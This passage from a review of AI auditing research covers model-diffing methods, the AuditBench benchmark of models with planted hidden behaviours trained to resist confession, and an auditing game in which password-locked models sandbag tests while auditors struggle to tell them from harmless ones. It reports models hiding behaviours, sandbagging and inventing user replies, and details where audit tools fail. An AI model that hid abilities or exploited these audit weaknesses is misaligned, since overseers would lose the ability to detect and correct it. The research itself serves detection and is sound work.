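Later work on the same benchmark looked at how training had changed the models, an approach called model diffing. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post, compares the weights before and after training. The change $\Delta W$ in any weight matrix can be split into simple patterns, ordered by strength:

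$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

The method adds only the first, strongest pattern to the original model, in the hope that it contains the planted behaviour and that weaker patterns contain the training against confession. The resulting model answers 15 fixed prompts about its unusual traits, and GPT-5 uses the replies to make ten guesses at the planted behaviour.

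The method succeeded on 85% to 98% of document-trained models but only 18% to 38% of transcript-trained ones. This is probably because it partly undoes the training against confession. Without that training, document-trained models readily describe themselves, while transcript-trained models rarely do. The post's explanation of what each pattern contains is unconfirmed. The figures are not directly comparable with those for AuditBench's own tools, because GPT-5 replaced Haiku 4.5 as the investigator and the method needs the original model.

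The method did poorly on the model from Anthropic's auditing game. With one pattern per matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the 52 errors. With three patterns, it identified three and began to suspect that reward models were involved. AuditBench models are probably easier to audit because each has only one planted behaviour.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a workshop paper by Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), adds a second method that needs only the models' output scores. The method amplifies the differences between the trained model's scores and a reference model's, so that words the training had suppressed reappear. It performed as well as the method based on weights, and it also worked when the researchers had no access to the original model and used a reference model prompted to be safe.

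Neither method uses named features. Researchers have also fitted sparse dictionaries to the differences between models. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), such a dictionary identified what a model had been fine-tuned for about as well as an agent that questioned the model repeatedly. The dictionary is useful because it gives auditors a fixed set of features to inspect. But *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that an ordinary language model describes how two models differ about as well as an SAE-based method, and usually in more abstract terms. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends sparse features as a first step for finding unexpected differences, which other methods must then validate.

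### Harmless models that look suspicious

All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour planted in them, and a run counts as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

A model can have unintended behaviours besides the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts and found that the target had invented a reply from the user in a fifth of them. Almost all of these came from KTO models. An error in the training data had caused the problem, and the researchers retrained the models and repeated their experiments. Before that, an agent that reported the invented replies would have been right but would have earned no credit.

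In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to distinguish harmless models from models that sandbag, meaning they hide their abilities by underperforming on a test. The red team trained two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, which did better on some tests if the prompt contained a password, and prepared three harmless models. Some of the five had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each harmless model was.

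After 160 hours of work, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models. One harmless model, Yew, was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra layers that did nothing. The layers made it look larger, so the auditors expected it to perform better and found its mistakes suspicious. An automated tool flagged another harmless model's score of 49.9% as suspiciously close to 50%.

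Evidence from inside the models was better but still ambiguous. Linear probes trained to detect deception gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests. But they also responded to double negatives in a harmless model, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them. In a second phase, the auditors trained each model on a single correct answer. Cedar's performance jumped, which exposed it. But a harmless model also improved by 10 percentage points on one test, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

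The auditors didn't use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, Taylor and colleagues applied Goodfire's SAE to Cedar and Oak, knowing that both were sandbagging. The most active features included some about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which could be weak evidence of deliberate failure. One feature, described as "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", activated more strongly in the tests than in ordinary chat, and this increase was larger in Cedar than in the original Llama model.

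That feature would have been hard to use in a blind audit. It wasn't among Cedar's most active features, so the auditors would have had to know to look for it. Its level during the tests stood out only after the researchers corrected for an unusually low level in ordinary chat, and it correlated only weakly with how much Cedar was sandbagging. The comparison also required the original model, which the auditors didn't have.

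An auditor could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the unmodified Llama model was withholding its abilities. On the same tests, its most active feature was described as "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model had refused nothing. The feature wasn't among its top 20 in ordinary chat. Taylor and colleagues remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

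These results don't support using SAE features to conclude that a model is harmless. The absence of a suspicious feature is only weak evidence, because SAE dictionaries vary so much between training runs. A suspicious feature can also be active in a harmless model, so finding one doesn't prove that a model is harmful. Auditors would need to know how often features look suspicious in models known to be harmless.

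Suppose 5 of 100 models have a hidden behaviour, and a tool flags 4 of them along with 19 of the 95 harmless ones. Of its 23 flags, 19 would be wrong. Of the 77 models it didn't flag, 76 (99%) would be harmless, but 95% of all the models were harmless to begin with. Nobody can do this calculation for SAE features from the sandbagging game, because the researchers applied the SAE to only two trained models, both of which had a hidden behaviour. Even for the methods the auditors used, three harmless models are too few to estimate an error rate.

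Some newer work includes the necessary controls. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a method on five pairs of models that differ only in whether they have a hidden behaviour. The method trains 3% to 25% of a model's parameters towards a suspected behaviour, which makes the behaviour more prominent in models that already have it. Training too many parameters removes the difference between models with and without the behaviour. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* applies a related standard, that an agent comparing two models that differ only in one conditional instruction should report that difference and no others. The same kind of control would work for SAE features.

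### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding by Minder and colleagues that narrow fine-tuning makes readable changes to a small part of a model's representations. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), Minder and colleagues argue that models fine-tuned this way are unrealistically easy to detect and therefore poor benchmarks for audits.

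Document-trained models pose a further problem because their training data describes the behaviour in words. The clearest successes for SAE features came from two such models, Anthropic's and the one that opposes AI regulation. The features may have been detecting what the training documents said about the behaviour. A behaviour that a model learns from badly designed rewards might come with no description. Transcript-trained models are closer to that case because they learn from examples, and they are also the models on which most tools helped little.

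Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. The red team in the sandbagging game trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model directly, so Cedar could underperform without reasoning about it first. A model that developed sandbagging by itself might have to plan it in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it. Cedar may also have had only a limited representation of itself as deceiving anyone. Taylor and colleagues suggest that tools for reading a model's internals might work better on a model that understood what it was doing, but note that a real sandbagger might not understand this either.

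The success rate on planted behaviours isn't a reliable estimate of the success rate in real audits, and it isn't clear whether it is too high or too low. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* also tests hidden behaviours that arose naturally in open models, which better match what auditors will face.

Auditors who examine a model before its release have no known answer to check their findings against. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* notes that these audits typically involve prompting the model and observing its responses, which can miss misaligned behaviour. Sparse readings can supplement this, although in the J-space example from Opus 4.6 the transcript already showed the misconduct. A feature reading would be more useful if it pointed to a behaviour that the transcripts did not show and auditors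 could then produce that behaviour with new prompts, as the AuditBench agent did with the model that opposed regulation.
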